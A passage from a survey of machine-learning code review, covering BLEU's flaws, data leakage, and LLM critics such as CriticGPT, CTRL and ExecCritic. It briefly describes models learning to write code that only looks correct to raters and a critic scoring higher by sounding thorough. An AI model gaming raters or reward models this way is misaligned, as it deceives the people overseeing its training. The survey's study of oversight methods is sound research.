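| Random subset | 87,872 | 5.63 | 6.18 |

The random subsets make this experiment convincing because they show that the improvement came from which comments the LLM kept. They also show that removing two-thirds of the fine-tuning data at random hardly matters. One reason may be that CodeReviewer had already been pretrained on about 2.5 million comments. Nobody had cleaned those comments in this way, which could also have limited the benefit of cleaning the much smaller fine-tuning set.

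BLEU improved only slightly, but human ratings improved more. On a scale of 1 to 5 for how much a comment helps the author revise the code, the average rose from 3.44 with the original data to 4.27 with GPT-3.5's selection. This is partly because raters were told to give low marks to the kind of question that the filter removed. Liu and colleagues also chose not to judge whether the comments were logically correct, because that often depends on code outside the hunk, so a clear, specific suggestion could get full marks even if it was wrong.

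Centellas-Claros and colleagues added their categories of unsuitable comments to the filter's prompt, but this made little difference. On their own sample, the best F1 for finding valid comments was 65%, while keeping every comment would have given 68%. These results are weak evidence of what filtering could achieve now, because they come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which are far weaker than current models.

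Filtering is also the wrong remedy for comments that depend on other code, because it leaves the model with fewer examples of what reviewers know about a project. Centellas-Claros and colleagues recommend giving models more context instead, and Tufano, Dabić and colleagues reached the same conclusion by examining the systems' failures.

In *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation*, Lin (2024) proposed using reviewers' experience of writing and reviewing code as a sign of how good their comments are. This fits Bosu and colleagues' finding that reviewers wrote more useful comments on files they had reviewed before. None of these remedies identifies which uncommented hunks contain problems. Somebody would have to review those hunks again to find out.

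### Rewriting the comments

Another approach is to keep most of the comments and improve their wording. Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui (2025), in *Harnessing Large Language Models for Curated Code Reviews*, used a larger, 70-billion-parameter version of Llama to grade 176,613 comments from CodeReviewer's data. They dropped 5,895 as irrelevant and had Llama rewrite the rest to be clearer, shorter and more polite.

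They then trained one model on 15,000 original comments and another on the rewritten versions of the same comments. The first had a BLEU score of 7.71 and the second 11.26, which they report as a 46% improvement. However, they tested each model against the kind of comments it was trained on, original or rewritten. The second model had to predict Llama's wording, which is probably much more regular than that of thousands of different reviewers. Its higher score could mean that it gives better advice, or only that the rewritten comments are easier to predict.

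Rewriting can also change what a comment means. One reviewer asked which number should stand for an invalid ID. Llama's version recommends 0 and adds a reason the reviewer hadn't given, "to maintain consistency with standard error handling conventions". The share of comments that Llama classed as giving specific instructions rose from 63% to 90% after rewriting, so the meaning of many comments probably changed in this way.

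A second experiment is more informative because the target stayed the same. Ben Sghaier and colleagues gave a model the submitted code with either the original or the rewritten comment, then compared its revision with the author's. The rewritten comments improved CodeBLEU, a version of BLEU for code, by 22%. Some of this gain may come from details that Llama added, since it could see the code change while rewriting.

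In the follow-up *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness*, Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui (2026) acknowledge that rewriting all the comments made them too uniform. For their new dataset, they keep 92,894 comments that Llama had rated highly and rewrite the other 77,824. The choice depends on Llama's scores for clarity, conciseness and civility. When two other LLMs graded a sample of comments, their scores correlated with Llama's at about 0.5 for clarity and only about 0.34 for conciseness. A different LLM would probably have selected a rather different set of comments to rewrite.

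### A high BLEU score for the opposite advice

BLEU combines four precisions, one for each length of word sequence:

BLEU = 100 · *b* · (*p*₁ · *p*₂ · *p*₃ · *p*₄)^(1/4)

Here *p*₁ is the share of the output's single words that also occur in the reference, *p*₂ is the share of its two-word sequences that do, and so on. The factor *b* lowers the score of an output that is shorter than the reference. For such an output, *b* = exp(1 − *r*/*c*), where *c* is the number of words in the output and *r* is the number in the reference.

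Suppose the shop's reviewer writes "We should not show zero stars when a product has no ratings", and a model generates "We should show zero stars when a product has no ratings". All 11 of the model's words are in the reviewer's comment, as are 9 of its 10 two-word sequences, 7 of its 9 three-word sequences and 6 of its 8 four-word sequences. The length factor is exp(1 − 12/11), or 0.91, so the BLEU score is 78, even though the model recommends the opposite of what the reviewer wanted.

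A second model generates "Unrated products need a 'no reviews yet' label." The advice is good and agrees with the reviewer, but it shares no two-word sequence with the reference, so its BLEU is 0. Researchers often use smoothing, an adjustment that would raise the score slightly.

Real outputs rarely score near 78. The models in the last section averaged about 5 on comments, and at that level a few common words can decide which comment scores higher. This explains why Codex's irrelevant comment about Docker scored higher than CodeReviewer's apt one. Codex's comment shares the words "this", "is", "a", "how" and "to" with the reviewer's. CodeReviewer's shares fewer words, but one of them is "info", the log setting the reviewer was discussing.

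Small differences in BLEU can also come from training settings. Liu and colleagues halved the batch size (the number of examples a model processes before each parameter update), and CodeReviewer's BLEU rose from 5.3 to 5.7. That gain was larger than the one from cleaning the data, and nearly as large as CodeReviewer's original lead over CodeT5. Only 4 of the 18 papers on comment generation and refinement in Heumüller and Ortmeier's survey tested whether their differences were statistically significant. Many also left out details that affect BLEU, such as how they split text into words.

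BLEU has the opposite problem in code refinement, where almost any output scores high. Li, Duan and colleagues included a baseline that returned the submitted code unchanged, and it had a BLEU of 58.75 with no exact matches. CodeReviewer's BLEU was only slightly higher than T5's (82.61 against 77.03), but it exactly matched twice as many revisions. Heumüller and Ortmeier recommend such a baseline and write that none of the papers they surveyed had one, although the CodeReviewer paper did.

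Exact match is easier to interpret and is the better of the two measures for code, but it is too strict for comments. CommentFinder's first suggestion matched the reviewer's words in 2.9% of cases. Tufano, Dabić and colleagues read a sample of the other suggestions and judged 2.2% of them correct too. Counting such suggestions would nearly double CommentFinder's success rate.

Heumüller and Ortmeier suggest comparing embeddings of whole sentences, which could match comments that make the same point in different words. Only one paper in the survey, on the retrieval system RevCom, had used this method. The available embedding models weren't trained to compare review comments, and it isn't clear that they would handle a missing "not" much better than BLEU does. Until a better metric exists, the survey recommends having people judge a sample of the output.

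### A decision tree with six features

A score is also hard to judge without a simple method to compare it with. In 15 of the 24 papers, the researchers compared their system only with other neural networks or with nothing. A network that beats another network may still do worse than a rule that a developer could apply in her head.

Heumüller and Ortmeier therefore trained a decision tree on CodeReviewer's data for change quality estimation. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its input, such as whether a change adds more than ten lines. This one used six features:

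- the length of the change
- the number of added lines
- the number of changed lines
- the average length of a token
- the share of tokens that are `if`
- the length of the old file

Training and testing the tree took about ten seconds on a laptop. The table compares it with two of the pretrained models and with a program that flags every hunk.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
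| Flag every hunk | 50.0% | 100% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| CodeT5 | 70.4% | 59.0% | 64.2% | 67.1% |
| Decision tree | 74.3% | 58.8% | 65.7% | 69.3% |
| CodeReviewer | 78.6% | 65.6% | 71.5% | 73.9% |

Accuracy is a meaningful measure here because half of the hunks in the data have comments. Using a few measures of size and complexity, the tree beats guessing by 19 percentage points, about four-fifths of CodeReviewer's 24-point advantage over guessing. CodeT5, with 220 million parameters, did worse than the tree.

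The comparison may slightly overstate the tree's performance, because Heumüller and Ortmeier tried all 2,047 combinations of 11 features and chose one whose precision and recall came close to CodeReviewer's. The comparison also doesn't prove that CodeReviewer relied on the size of the change. They propose testing this by combining the two kinds of model. If the combination did better than CodeReviewer alone, CodeReviewer must have failed to learn some of these simple features.

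Still, the tree has no information about what the code does, so it would give the same score to a correct loop and to one that runs one iteration too many. An F1 of around 65% on this dataset is therefore no evidence that a model understands code. For comment generation, the survey recommends CommentFinder as the simple baseline.

### Balanced, filtered and out-of-order data

In the reviews that Li, Duan and colleagues collected, hunks without comments were two to three times as common as hunks with them. They removed enough uncommented hunks to make the two groups equal, which makes CodeReviewer's precision look better than it would be in use. Balancing the training data can help a model learn about the rarer group, but this reason doesn't apply to the test data.

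Heavy filtering, as in the data for AUGER and the 2021 revision network, also makes a test easier than real review and less representative of it. This conflicts with the advice to remove noise. Liu and colleagues handled the conflict well by leaving the test set unchanged and reporting separate scores for the valid comments.

A third problem is time leakage, which occurs when a model trains on code or reviews newer than those in its test set. Suppose the shop's `average_rating` lacks the check for an empty list in March and has it in May. If a random split puts the May version in the training data and the March version in the test data, the model could reproduce the missing lines from its training data. A tool reviewing the code in March could not have trained on the May version.

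The remedy is to sort the data by date and test only on changes made after the last training example. Heumüller and Ortmeier write that only one paper explicitly discussed the problem, although their summaries mention splits by date in both Hellendoorn and colleagues' study and the paper on RevSpot, a 2022 system that predicts which lines will get comments. The DACE and DeepReview papers used ten-fold cross-validation and don't explain how the researchers kept later changes out of the training data.

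CodeReviewer's data is safer, because the training and test examples come from different projects. Even so, Heumüller and Ortmeier find it puzzling that CodeReviewer's match rate rose by only two percentage points when it was allowed ten guesses instead of one, while most other systems matched many more revisions. They suggest overfitting or some form of leakage as possible explanations. CodeReviewer's ten guesses may also have been very similar to each other.

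The survey doesn't estimate how much leakage raised the scores. Tufano, Dabić and colleagues found little repeated code between AUGER's training and test sets. At least seven of the roughly 1,000 test examples had the same code as a training example, but with a different comment.

### Which changes did the systems get right?

An average score also doesn't show which types of change a model gets right. Tufano, Dabić and colleagues sorted the outputs of T5, CodeReviewer and CommentFinder into 120 types of change. They picked similar numbers of right and wrong outputs, so their results show which types were easier or harder, but not how often a user would get a right answer.

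| Task | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|
| Comment generation | Adding or removing an exception, replacing an operator, renaming a variable, improving tests | Moving code elsewhere, renaming a method, adding log messages, improving performance |
| Code refinement | Formatting, limiting where a variable can be used | Reverting a change, correcting wrong behaviour, changing the condition of an `if` |

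Many of the easier comments are routine. CommentFinder was correct on every comment about adding or removing an exception, because reviewers had already made the same request about similar methods. The systems sometimes flagged a poor method name but failed to suggest a good one. Comments about performance often depended on knowledge of the project.

A model can easily produce a stock comment such as "Please revert this change", but it can't carry out that request if its input doesn't include the old code. Formatting requests are easier to carry out, since an ordinary code formatter can add a missing space without any training. Tufano, Dabić and colleagues recommend removing such examples from the tests because they inflate the exact-match rate.

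T5 did better on smaller revisions. The ones it got right needed a median of two edits to the code's syntax tree, compared with four for the ones it got wrong. CodeReviewer showed no such difference, which the researchers think may be because it works from diffs.

Both models did poorly on complex bug fixes, even when the reviewer's comment described the problem. This hardly affects the overall scores, because bugs are a small part of the data. Llama classed 19% of the comments in CodeReviewer's dataset as bug fixes and 80% as refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does), so a model could match every refactoring comment without ever finding a bug.

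The scores are more reliable for comparing models on the same data. In code refinement, CodeReviewer's exact-match rate was about six percentage points higher than CodeT5's on a test set of about 13,000 examples. A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance, and the same noise and strict metric applied to both models, so it is good evidence that pretraining on reviews helped with carrying out reviewers' requests. The gap of half a BLEU point in comment generation is much weaker evidence. Neither result shows how many bugs a model would catch. Measuring that requires code with known bugs and a way to check whether a comment identifies them.

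## How is an LLM critic trained, and what does it catch?

In June 2024, OpenAI published CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained mostly on code with known bugs. The company built it to help the people who rate ChatGPT's answers catch mistakes they often miss, rather than to review pull requests.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. If a rater misses a bug, training rewards code that only looks correct. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), ChatGPT's mistakes become subtler and harder for raters to spot as the model improves.

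A critic can help because checking a reported bug is usually easier than finding one. A rater who reads that `average_rating` crashes on an empty list can confirm it in seconds, even if she would not have thought to try one herself.

### The forerunner: critiques of summaries

Two years earlier, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested this idea on summaries at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. Their raters wrote questions about stories and articles, such as a request to summarise a story's setting. Language models then learned from human examples to answer the questions and to criticise the answers. The models still learned by imitation, like the comment generators trained on review logs, but the people who wrote these critiques did so for training and were trying to name a flaw each time.

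In the main experiment, raters listed all the flaws they could find in a summary, alone or with up to eight critiques from the model. With the critiques, they found about 50% more flaws. Most of the additional flaws were minor, and some might not have been real, since raters can believe a false critique.

Saunders and colleagues asked some raters to write deliberately misleading summaries and to record the flaw they had hidden in each. Other raters found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% without them. The raters who wrote the misleading summaries also judged whether the flaws others reported were valid. They accepted 71% of the flaws reported with critiques and 73% of those reported without, so the critiques didn't make raters noticeably more gullible.

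The model's critiques were still much less helpful than those people wrote. The models also seemed to recognise some poor answers without being able to point out what was wrong with them, and the researchers found no clear sign that this gap narrowed in larger models.

### What CriticGPT receives and what it writes

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic, CriticGPT, on code instead of summaries and with RLHF instead of imitation. CriticGPT receives a question and an answer, and writes a critique made up of passages quoted from the answer, each followed by a comment. It therefore has the request that the code was meant to satisfy, whereas CodeReviewer received only a diff hunk.

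One question asks for a Python function that opens a file, but only if the file is inside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's answer contains this check:

```python
if not absolute_file_path.startswith(absolute_safe_dir):
```

CriticGPT quoted the line and warned that users could get around the check with a similarly named directory or a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another location. This is correct. For example, the path `/safedir_old/passwords.txt` also starts with `/safedir`, so the function would open it. CriticGPT suggested Python's `os.path.commonpath` instead, which fixes the problem with similar names but not with links.

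The same critique listed the function's read-only file access as a problem, although the question never mentioned writing to files. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that CriticGPT overstated the other problems in this code.

### Inserting bugs and describing them

Most of the training data came from tampering, which means deliberately inserting a known bug into code so that a critique can be checked against it. The process had five steps:

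1. A contractor edits a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT wrote, then describes the bug as if he had caught it in a review.
2. He checks that an existing LLM critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI didn't strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler.
3. He compares three critiques written by models, with his own description as a fourth. He rates each from 1 to 7 on whether it includes the inserted bug, misses another serious problem, contains a nitpick or contains a hallucinated bug (one that does not exist). He also rates how concise it is and how good it is overall.
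4. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the overall rankings.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the critic so that it writes critiques to which the reward model gives high scores.

Suppose ChatGPT had written the shop's `average_rating` correctly, and a contractor deleted the two lines that handle an empty list. He describes the bug as "This divides by zero when a product has no ratings yet." One model writes "Unrated products will crash this function", another suggests a clearer name for `total`, and a third writes that `sum` doesn't work on whole numbers. The contractor can easily rank the first critique highest, although it shares almost no words with his description. CodeReviewer had to reproduce the human comment, but here the description records a known bug, so a person can check a critique against it however the critique is worded.

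Raters' judgments of critiques are less reliable when the code is unmodified. A rater may struggle to verify an obscure claim, fail to notice a serious bug that every critique missed, or prefer the critique with the better style. Many answers also contain no serious bug. When McAleese and colleagues had two people compare the same pair of critiques, the two raters often disagreed about unmodified code but agreed much more often when the code had a known bug. Raters agreed most on whether a critique mentioned that bug.

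The researchers also trained critics without any tampered code. These critics did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs, probably because inconsistent ratings produce a poor reward model. However, GPT-4 rather than people graded this comparison.

Even with tampering, the training signal depends partly on opinion, because the reward model is trained on the contractors' overall rankings. A critic could still score higher by sounding thorough. But a contractor who knows about a serious bug has good reason to rank a polished critique lower if it misses that bug.

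The dataset was fairly small. The paper's token counts imply that it had about 7,300 answers with a contractor's description of a bug and about 5,700 without one. CodeReviewer was fine-tuned on about nine times as many examples.

To check that tampering left no obvious traces, the researchers trained classifiers to identify tampered code. Small classifiers did badly, and larger ones did better. The critics caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time even on the 10% of examples where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, so they did not simply miss the same bugs.

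### Choosing among 28 critiques

A critic that lists more problems catches more bugs but also makes more false claims. McAleese and colleagues added a procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search to adjust this balance without retraining the critic. It resembles the beam search in the 2019 revision network, except that it keeps the partial outputs with the highest reward scores instead of the most probable ones.

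1. A program adds the marker that opens a quotation, which forces the critic to pick out a piece of the code and comment on it. The critic writes four versions.
2. The reward model scores the versions, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program reopens both critiques by removing their endings and adding the marker again. The critic writes four continuations of each.
4. The program repeats the selection and continuation until there have been four rounds of writing.
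5. From the critiques of all four rounds, it chooses the one with the highest value of `rm_score + LENGTH_MODIFIER * num_highlights`.

The first round produces 4 critiques, and each of the other three produces 2 × 4 = 8. The total is 4 × (2 × 3 + 1) = 28.

In the formula, `rm_score` is the reward model's score and `num_highlights` is the number of quoted passages. `LENGTH_MODIFIER` is the bonus for each passage. With invented scores for three critiques, the choice changes as follows:

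| Critique | Quoted passages | Reward score | Total, bonus 0 | Total, bonus 0.2 | Total, bonus 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.5 | **1.5** | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| B | 4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | **2.0** | 3.2 |
| C | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.7 | **3.5** |

A higher bonus leads to longer critiques, which raises recall and lowers precision. McAleese and colleagues tried four bonus values, which gave averages of two to five quoted passages. Their main results use the value that averaged four passages.

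### What CriticGPT caught

The human reviewers came from the same pool of contractors that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They took a median of about 50 minutes per critique, and could run the code and consult reference manuals.

The researchers used two sets of test code. One contained inserted bugs kept out of the training data. The other contained natural bugs, ChatGPT's own mistakes that an earlier rater had noticed. Contractors compared critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

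| Comparison | Bugs | How often contractors preferred the first |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a human reviewer | Inserted | Over 80% |
| CriticGPT against a human reviewer | Natural | 62.8% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | Natural | 62.7% |
| Human with CriticGPT against human alone | Natural | 60.4% |

Ties count as half a win, so the human critique was at least as good as the critic's in 37% or more of the comparisons on natural bugs. A person had already found these bugs, so the comparisons can't measure how often the critic finds bugs that people overlook, which is what OpenAI wanted it to do.

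The inserted bugs are better for that purpose. CriticGPT had an advantage because it had trained on similar bugs, but ChatGPT, which had no special training as a critic, also caught many more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did. The contractors' check in step 2 should, if anything, have made the bugs harder for LLMs.

McAleese and colleagues think the human reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments. Some reviewers also didn't know the libraries the code used, and some bugs were hard to catch. The researchers are sure some people could beat the models, so the result applies to the contractors who rate ChatGPT's code, not to the best programmers.

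They also trained critics of several sizes to estimate how much the critic training helped. They extrapolated that a ChatGPT model would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to miss as few inserted bugs as CriticGPT did without the search.

This figure probably overstates the benefit for real mistakes. On natural bugs, CriticGPT without the search could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT, partly because it had learned to ignore types of error that contractors rarely inserted. OpenAI had also trained the production version of ChatGPT with more data and compute. CriticGPT had higher precision and recall on natural bugs than a version of ChatGPT with similar training, and this comparison is better evidence that the critic training helped.

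In another experiment, the researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that one contractor had rated "flawless", most of which weren't about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When contractors rerated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% received similarly low ratings.

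The two percentages have different denominators, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic flagged. If CriticGPT had flagged half of the answers, it would have found serious problems in 12% of all answers. The critiques may also have persuaded some contractors of problems that didn't exist. Still, the experiment shows that a critic trained on Python can point people to errors in other kinds of answers.

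### False alarms and teamwork

CriticGPT's critiques contained fewer nitpicks and hallucinated bugs than ChatGPT's, but many more than human reviewers' did. McAleese and colleagues call the absolute rate "still quite high".

In a test of how people and CriticGPT worked together, reviewers received a form that already contained its comments. They often kept a comment unchanged or deleted it, and less often reworded one or added their own. The resulting critiques were more comprehensive than those of reviewers working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. These critiques had fewer false or trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, but more than those of unaided reviewers.

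The reviewers therefore acted mainly as a filter. Contractors preferred the joint critiques to unaided human ones 60.4% of the time, about as often as they preferred critiques by CriticGPT alone. But the joint critiques balanced finding real problems and avoiding false claims better than any setting of the search did.

The filter sometimes fails. OpenAI reports that raters made some labelling mistakes after seeing hallucinated bugs. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested a different assistant, which gave raters its judgement along with evidence and reasoning. When that assistant was wrong, raters did worse than without help. This finding is less encouraging than Saunders and colleagues' result with summaries.

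An experiment on competitive programming gave a poor result too. Contractors received two solutions to a hard problem, each with a critique. One solution had passed its tests and the other had failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to choose the correct solution and couldn't run the code. The critiques made no significant difference.

The researchers suspect the critic had too little computing power for this task. They had to generate many solutions to get a correct one and a convincing wrong one, but used only one critique for each. The critic was also an early version without the search.

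McAleese and colleagues did not test whether ChatGPT would write better code after training on ratings made with a critic's help, because the test would have been too expensive. They assume that catching more bugs leads to better training data. But if a critic consistently makes the same mistake, raters could repeat it in their ratings, and the model could learn it.

### Short programs and artificial bugs

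The code was short, averaging 300 to 400 tokens. CriticGPT couldn't look at other files, so it couldn't detect the shop's `None` crash if `rating_label` were in a different file. The researchers also didn't study bugs spread over many lines.

Inserted bugs were also more severe on average, and harder for people to find, than the mistakes LLMs make by themselves. McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to insert the bugs, which might produce more natural ones.

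*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes a similar system, in which one model both inserts bugs into a software project and repairs them, with tests that define each bug. Simply prompting the model to insert bugs produced superficial changes to single lines. The researchers also made harder bugs from the model's failed repairs, which are real mistakes by a model. Training with a steady supply of new bugs worked better than training only on bugs from earlier rounds. The system trains a model to repair code, but the same bugs could presumably train a critic.

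### Rewarding critiques that lead to working code

Tampering needs people to insert bugs and to judge critiques. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, replaced both jobs with tests. In their method, CTRL, a critic comments on a solution to a programming problem, then a second model revises the solution. The critic's reward is 1 if the revised code passes all the tests and 0 otherwise.

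Training has two stages. In the first, a model writes critiques with the test results available as hints, and the critic learns to imitate these critiques without the hints. In the second, the critic writes a group of critiques for the same solution. The advantage of critique *i* is

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − *μ*) / *σ*

where *R*ᵢ is its reward, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight critiques lead to working code, those two have an advantage of 1.73 and the other six have −0.58. Training makes the first two more likely and the others less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the critic learns nothing from that solution.

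Both models were versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters. The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems. The table's middle columns give percentages of all solutions.

| Critic | Wrong solutions fixed | Correct solutions broken | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7.88% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, no critic training | 2.30% | 1.82% | 8.36% |
| GPT-4o, no critic training | 4.85% | 2.06% | 10.67% |
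| CTRL, first stage only | 3.52% | 3.03% | 8.36% |
| CTRL | 4.73% | 0.85% | 11.76% |
| CTRL, five rounds of critique | 9.21% | 0.85% | 16.24% |

CTRL was a better critic than GPT-4o, a stronger model, because it broke less than half as many correct solutions in one round. It fixed slightly fewer incorrect ones. CTRL's critiques also helped when GPT-4o wrote the solutions, raising the pass rate from 20.61% to 23.03% after one round and 25.45% after five.

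The gains were smaller on LiveCodeBench, a set of more recent problems, where CTRL raised Qwen2.5-Coder's pass rate from 30.54% to 33.21%. When GPT-4o wrote the solutions to these problems, CTRL helped less than the untrained Qwen critic.

Rewarding successful revision also has a flaw, since a vague or mistaken critique earns the full reward if the second model happens to fix the code anyway. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a related weakness in experiments on mathematics problems, where critics trained with this kind of reward did not learn to tell correct answers from wrong ones reliably. Depending on the details of the reward, they either left too many wrong answers unchallenged or caused the second model to change too many correct ones.

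Xi and colleagues therefore first rewarded the critic for a correct verdict on the original answer. In a second stage, they added the reward for successful revision and kept part of the first reward. With a 7-billion-parameter model on the MATH benchmark, the critic's verdicts were right 85.2% of the time, compared with 71.4% for CTRL's method. Final answers were correct 58.4% of the time, compared with 53.9% for CTRL's method and 45.7% without a critic.

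Learning to judge code can also help a model write it. *Critique-Coder* (2025) reports that a small model trained on both tasks scored 59.0 on LiveCodeBench, 2.4 points higher than when it was trained only to write code. Training only on critiques gave worse results than training only on writing code.

Cao and He (2026), in *ExecuCritic*, trained a critic and a coding model together. A test gives every failed program the same reward, even if one has a small slip and another is hopeless. The critic estimates how likely each program is to pass, which can separate the two. For program *i*, the coding model's advantage becomes

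*Ã*ᵢ = *A*ᵢ + *α* · *ρ* · *S*ᵢ

where *A*ᵢ is the usual advantage from the tests, *S*ᵢ is the critic's standardised score and *α* is a fixed weight. The factor *ρ* is the rank correlation between the critic's scores and the test results for that group of programs. If the critic's scores don't match the results, *ρ* is close to zero and the critic has little influence.

On six programming benchmarks, the average pass rate was 48.3% after training with a critic, up from 44.9% after the same kind of training without one. On software repair tasks, the trained critic also chose which candidate solutions to test, and the number of test runs per solved task fell from 18.6 to 10.7.

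### Critics that write tests

A critic can also give its criticism as a test. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) separates writing the test from repairing the code, because a model that misses a case when fixing a bug will probably miss it when testing the fix too. One model reads the bug description and the faulty project, then writes a test. A second model repairs the code and can revise the repair up to five times if the test fails, but it can't change the test.

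One of their examples resembles the shop's bug. In the web framework Django, the first repair checked an argument's type only if the argument was non-empty, so an empty list skipped the check. The test caught this, and the second repair fixed it.

To train the test writer, the researchers ran each test on the faulty code, a reference repair and up to eight other repairs known to be correct or incorrect. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct repairs that pass the test and the share of incorrect repairs that fail it.

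| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| No valid test submitted | −0.2 |
| The faulty code doesn't fail the test, or the reference repair doesn't pass it | 0 |
| Both behave as they should, balanced accuracy below 80% | 0.2 |
| Both behave as they should, balanced accuracy from 80% to just under 100% | 0.5 |
| Both behave as they should, balanced accuracy 100% | 1 |

Suppose three of four correct repairs pass a test and all four incorrect ones fail it. The balanced accuracy is (75% + 100%) / 2 = 87.5%, so the reward is 0.5. The reward penalizes tests for being too strict or too lenient, much as OpenAI's contractors marked critiques down for both hallucinated and missed bugs.

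Before training, only 22.2% of the critic's tests were valid, meaning they failed on the faulty code and passed on the reference repair. Using these tests lowered the share of bugs that the second model fixed from 61.2% to 57.3%. Training raised the share of valid tests to 62.2%. With both models trained, the system fixed 72.6% of the bugs, 11.4 points more than the untrained second model fixed without tests. The second model's training accounted for 7.1 of those points, and the tests, which required more computation, added 4.3.

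### Reviews that no test can check

All of these methods need code whose correct behaviour a test can define. That excludes comments on maintainability, which make up much of code review. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) notes that tests can check a patch but not a review comment. Lists of known problems are also incomplete. When people repeatedly examined the same 50 pull requests, each pass found real problems that earlier passes had missed.

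*Sphinx* (2026) tries to fill this gap with checklists. A model turns the differences between two versions of the code into specific items that a review should mention, and the reward depends on how well the generated review covers those items. A penalty discourages reviews that are much longer or shorter than the reference. Scoring against a checklist is more flexible than matching a reviewer's words, but a model could still get no credit for finding a real problem that isn't on the list.

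Special training may also matter less for some judgements now that general models can reason at length before answering. In *CodeJudgeBench*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of answers to coding tasks and asked which one was correct. Qwen3-8B, a small general reasoning model, beat specially trained judges with up to 70 billion parameters. But for all the models, swapping the order of the two answers could change the verdict. The test also didn't require the models to explain bugs.

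OpenAI has since trained a new code reviewer as part of its Codex models. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that CriticGPT shaped their methods but wasn't suitable for practical use. The new reviewer can search the whole project and run code. In their tests, GPT-5 found more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms when it had these abilities, and training specifically for code review improved the results further.

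McAleese and colleagues had left open how many false alarms a critic should risk to catch another bug. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the answer depends on how the critic is used. A critic that helps train a coding model should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if it is oversensitive. For a reviewer that developers use every day, Trębacz and colleagues accept missing some bugs to reduce false alarms, because people stop using a tool that wastes their time.

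## How much of the difference comes from the larger model?

The CriticGPT paper cites two earlier review systems, DeepCodeReviewer and AUGER. McAleese and colleagues write that their system looks very different because it builds on much more powerful pretrained models and mainly reviews LLM-written code.

But AUGER was a pretrained model too, so the claim has to be about how strong the pretrained model is. One way to test it is to change only the model and keep the human-written code and comments the same, as several groups have done with the CodeReviewer dataset.

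### Thirty times as many parameters

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA-Reviewer*, fine-tuned the smallest version of LLaMA, a general language model from Meta. That version has 6.7 billion parameters, about 30 times as many as CodeReviewer.

Adjusting all of them would have been expensive, so the researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A transformer stores most of its parameters in large matrices. LoRA freezes each matrix it adapts, *W*₀, and adds the product of two much thinner ones:

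*W* = *W*₀ + *W*(down) · *W*(up)

If *W*₀ is 4,096 × 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, *W*(down) is 4,096 × 16 and *W*(up) is 16 × 4,096, so together they have about 131,000 numbers to train. Across the whole model, Lu and colleagues trained 8.4 million parameters, or about 0.13% of the total.

| Model | Parameters | Quality estimation, F1 | Comments, BLEU | Refinement, BLEU |
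|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 220 million | 64.2% | 4.83 | 80.82 |
| CodeReviewer | 220 million | 71.5% | 5.32 | 82.61 |
| LLaMA-Reviewer | 6.7 billion | 70.5% | 5.70 | 82.27 |

LLaMA-Reviewer and CodeReviewer score about the same, but CodeReviewer had been pretrained on millions of real reviews and LLaMA had not. CodeT5 also lacked that pretraining, so it is a better baseline for the effect of a stronger general model. LLaMA-Reviewer beat CodeT5 on all three tasks, by about as much as CodeReviewer did. On these scores, using a much larger general model improved results about as much as extra pretraining on reviews. The comparison doesn't include a model with both.

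The F1 scores don't show how differently the two models behave. Lu and colleagues chose a threshold that gave LLaMA-Reviewer a recall of 83.5% and a precision of 61%. On this balanced test set, it therefore flagged about 53% of the hunks that reviewers had not commented on, compared with 18% for CodeReviewer. If only 10% of hunks had comments, its precision would fall to about 15%, half of what CodeReviewer's would be. With the default threshold, LLaMA-Reviewer's precision was 88.6%, presumably with much lower recall.

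On Rosalia Tufano and colleagues' dataset of Java methods, the larger model's review comments had a BLEU of 5.04, lower than the 7.39 of the T5 with 60 million parameters. Lu and colleagues blame the format of the data, which lacks the spacing and code comments present in LLaMA's pretraining data. This is plausible, but they inferred it by comparing two different datasets and did not test it by reformatting one of them.

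### Newer models and the same old comments

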